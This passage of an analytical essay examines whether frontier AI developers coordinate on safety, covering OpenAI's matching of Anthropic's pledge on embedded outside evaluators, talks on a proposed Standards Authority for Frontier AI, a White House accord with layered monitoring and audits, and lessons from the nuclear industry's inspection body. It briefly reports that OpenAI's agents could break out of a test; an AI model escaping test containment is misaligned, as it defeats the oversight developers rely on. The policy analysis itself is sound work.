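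The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the essay within hours and promised that OpenAI would match the pledge. Anthropic had shared a plan. Its pledge and Altman's reply were both public, so the two companies had something close to common knowledge of them.

Anthropic described its step as unilateral, but OpenAI's promise is probably the best recent candidate for an adjustment. OpenAI had known since July that its agents could break out of a test, yet it promised this particular remedy just after Anthropic did. Its promise to "match" suggests it was responding to Anthropic's decision as well as to the danger. Still, OpenAI may have already been planning something similar and seen a good moment to announce it.

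*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei's explanation for why rivals copy such practices. Amodei says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

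If OpenAI matched the pledge for this reason, it acted because of what Anthropic had done, and the companies didn't need to negotiate. A shop that cuts its prices because its neighbour did is also responding to a rival, but that isn't coordination on the strict view. Matching the pledge is different because it has a common benefit. The neighbour would rather the shop kept its prices high, whereas Anthropic says it wants others to copy its safety practices, even though it then loses an advantage in recruiting.

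thezvi likes this effect but sees a weakness in it. People who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice in order to fit in, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about it. Those companies might still adopt a good practice, but they could drop it once they noticed that it wasn't helping them hire.

A promise is also only a small change in behaviour. OpenAI will have accepted a constraint when outside evaluators work in its offices and can publish criticism it dislikes. It's unclear whether any work there yet. Amodei evidently doesn't expect voluntary matching to be enough. His November proposals would require embedded evaluators by law because, in his words, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

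The evaluators could eventually help with the June commitment too. If the same organisation had employee-level access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could tell each whether the other had stopped a training run. Like Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, it would provide the verification a conditional pause needs.

### Talks about a standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been discussing common rules. The talks began before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on September 15 that the talks had been going on for several weeks, and cited airlines as an industry in which rivals help one another with safety.

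The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were exploring a body modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar in July, with backing from the US government. By late September, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

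The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A summary of that report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists what it would do:

- support outside testing of models before developers deploy them
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
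- accredit independent auditors.

The third task could produce the clearest adjustment. Developers currently interpret their own promises, and each has a reason to choose a convenient interpretation. If OpenAI accepts a stricter interpretation because Anthropic and Google also accept it, OpenAI has changed its behaviour on either baseline. Common rules for reporting incidents would make sharing safety information more useful, but they wouldn't by themselves make anyone respond to a report.

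In September, the working group still hadn't decided who could join SAFA. It also hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave this to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members thought had too few resources. Someone who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would help, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body in response to public concern without solving the problem.

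The talks don't meet the third condition. The participants must have learned something about one another's intentions, and all three could expect to benefit from rules that also restrict their competitors, but no company has publicly changed a release or a training run because of the talks. By early December, there was no sign that SAFA had launched. The companies' timetable allowed for this, so it is weak evidence about whether they will succeed.

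A more serious problem is that Meta and many developers of open models weren't expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA might include them later if their models became capable enough. Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta's position is that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. If the three members agreed to delay a dangerous kind of model, they could still lose customers to a company that hadn't.

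The companies first asked for federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House had considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to 李's summary. The effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

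Meta signed the voluntary White House accord of September 29, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, internal teams check that the monitoring works, outside auditors check the whole system, and a committee of the board reviews the audits and enforces any repairs. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

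According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories met officials on December 3 and agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outsiders examine them, so hiring an external auditor may not be much of a change. Meta hiring one would be more informative, given Zuckerberg's opposition to common standards. Even then, Meta might be responding mainly to the president, who invited the companies to sign, and might have signed regardless of what its competitors did. The accord could change what all six companies do without any of them responding to the others.

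The companies have since gone back to asking for government limits. On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans and said developers should have to prove their safeguards before going further. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The three rivals could easily have chosen the same day independently because it was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, though similar requests within hours of each other look planned.

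### What the nuclear industry added to incident reports

SAFA would have much in common with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's own inspection body. The Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends the nuclear industry as a model for AI companies. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

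The Three Mile Island accident followed a failure to pass on a warning. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised their mistake in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to give operators clearer instructions. It still hadn't done so when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the operators there made a similar mistake.

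This is good evidence that sharing incident reports matters, but not that reports are insufficient, since the operators never received one. Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, is a better test of whether reports are enough. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, failed to correct the problems. In March 1987, the government regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to Philadelphia Electric's board, and the company's most senior executives soon left. Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO.

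Philadelphia Electric and its peers knew what was wrong, but the company didn't act until it faced a shutdown and an angry board. The case suggests that even reports from visiting inspectors can fail to prompt action if a company can ignore them without consequences, though one badly run plant can't show how often this happened elsewhere.

INPO's inspections give companies several reasons to respond. The inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants and rate each plant they visit. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The companies' jointly owned insurer also considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a poorly rated plant can cost more to insure even if it never has an accident.

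Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* how insurers can act somewhat like regulators. They can monitor customers, charge riskier ones more, and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect.

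Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurance could make frontier developers safer. He favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers, that covers a few major developers against catastrophic risks. He doesn't expect one to appear unless governments require the right kind of insurance.

In the example of delay and release, suppose h is 0.8, so that both firms release however clearly they understand the danger. If an insurer then charges 1.5 more to any firm that releases without the fix, h rises to 2.3 and each firm delays whatever the other does. An incident report can't have this effect unless the firms learn from it that the harm to themselves is much greater than they thought.

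Each firm would then be delaying in its own interest, which isn't coordination on the strict view. If the nuclear companies coordinated, they did it earlier, when each agreed to let its competitors inspect and rate its plants because the others agreed to do the same.

INPO's history doesn't show how much each of these measures contributed, because it began inspecting plants and analysing incidents at about the same time, while the government was tightening its own rules. Nuclear companies also had an easier task than AI developers. Most of them sold electricity in areas where they had no competitors, so they could tell one another about their failures without losing customers. And inspectors can find a reactor far more easily than a hidden copy of a model.

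AI developers have begun to share information about incidents, and some have promised to allow outside inspections. No insurer yet charges a developer more for ignoring what the inspectors find.

The table below applies the three conditions to these cases, using the informed baseline for changed actions.

| Case | Joint knowledge | Common benefit | Changed action | What the public evidence can't show |
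|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluation, 2025 | Yes, both companies published | Yes, both got an outside test | Probably the access they gave each other | Whether either changed a model because of the results |
| Sharing to detect copied models | At least mutual knowledge of what they share | Yes for the companies, unclear for the public | Possibly the sharing itself | Whether each shares only because the others do, and how many copiers they have stopped |
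| Summer pauses, 2026 | Yes, about the incidents they disclosed | Probably | None that we know of | Whether either would have restarted sooner if the other had carried on |
| Anthropic's offer to pause | Yes, the offer was public | Expected if others also pause | None, because nobody has met the condition | Whether Anthropic would keep its word |
| Pledges on outside evaluators | Yes, both pledges were public | Probably | Probably OpenAI's promise | Whether OpenAI would have made the promise anyway |
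| Talks and planned standards body | Among the three companies | Expected | None yet | What the companies have told one another, and what each would accept |
| INPO | Yes, through ratings and meetings | Yes | Probably the companies' agreement to inspections | How much reports, inspections and insurance each contributed |
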